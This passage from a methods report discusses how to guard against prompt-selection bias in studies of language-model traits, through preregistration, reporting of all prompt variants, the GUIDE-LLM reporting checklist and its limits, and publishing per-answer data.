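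Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers who select the best prompt to check it on new questions. This removes the part of its advantage that came from luck with particular questions, but not the part that came from a wording that raises the score on every question. A claim about a model's general level of caution therefore has to be checked with new wordings as well. Researchers can select items in the same way, since Meyer and colleagues found that a profile caused by response bias changes with the items.

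### What to fix in advance and what to publish

The most direct protection against selection is to decide on the analysis before seeing the main results. For a trait study, that means writing down the items, the full set of wordings, the number of repeats, the model versions, the judges, the scoring rule and the treatment of refusals. The plan also names the main statistic and the comparison that would count against the claim. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a template for registering the plan publicly.

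Pilot studies inevitably lead to some changes, and the report should include these too. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends that researchers summarize, in a supplement, the other models, prompts and settings they seriously explored. Readers who know that the published wording was one of ten can allow for the inflation that comes from choosing among them.

The broadest agreement on what to publish is *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist for behavioural and social science that Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues published in July 2026 in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They asked 68 experts to rate possible items, then asked 80 to vote on a revised list. The 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the votes apply both to studies that use language models as tools and to studies of the models themselves.

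Several items on the checklist are directly relevant to trait scores. Researchers should give the exact model version and the date of access, because a name like "GPT-4" covers many versions. They should state whether each prompt began a new conversation and whether the model had access to earlier sessions. They should also report the temperature, the number of runs, any standing instructions and the exact prompts. If they revised the prompts during the study, they should say whether they planned the revisions in advance or made them after seeing some of the answers. If they collected several answers, they should describe how they selected or combined them.

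But a researcher could complete the whole checklist after testing a single wording. No item requires reporting the spread across prompt variants, and explaining the prompt design and comparing prompts are both optional. Feuerriegel and colleagues call the checklist a minimum standard, and it covers transparency rather than measurement. A trait study therefore also has to report the score for every wording, the spread between repeats, how often models change rank, and an interval that includes prompt variance.

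Publishing the data with one row per answer is the simplest way to make all of this checkable. Each row should contain the model version, item, wording, repeat number, judge, original text and score. Readers can then calculate a percentile or disagreement rate that the researchers left out, or find, for example, that two casual wordings caused most of the spread.
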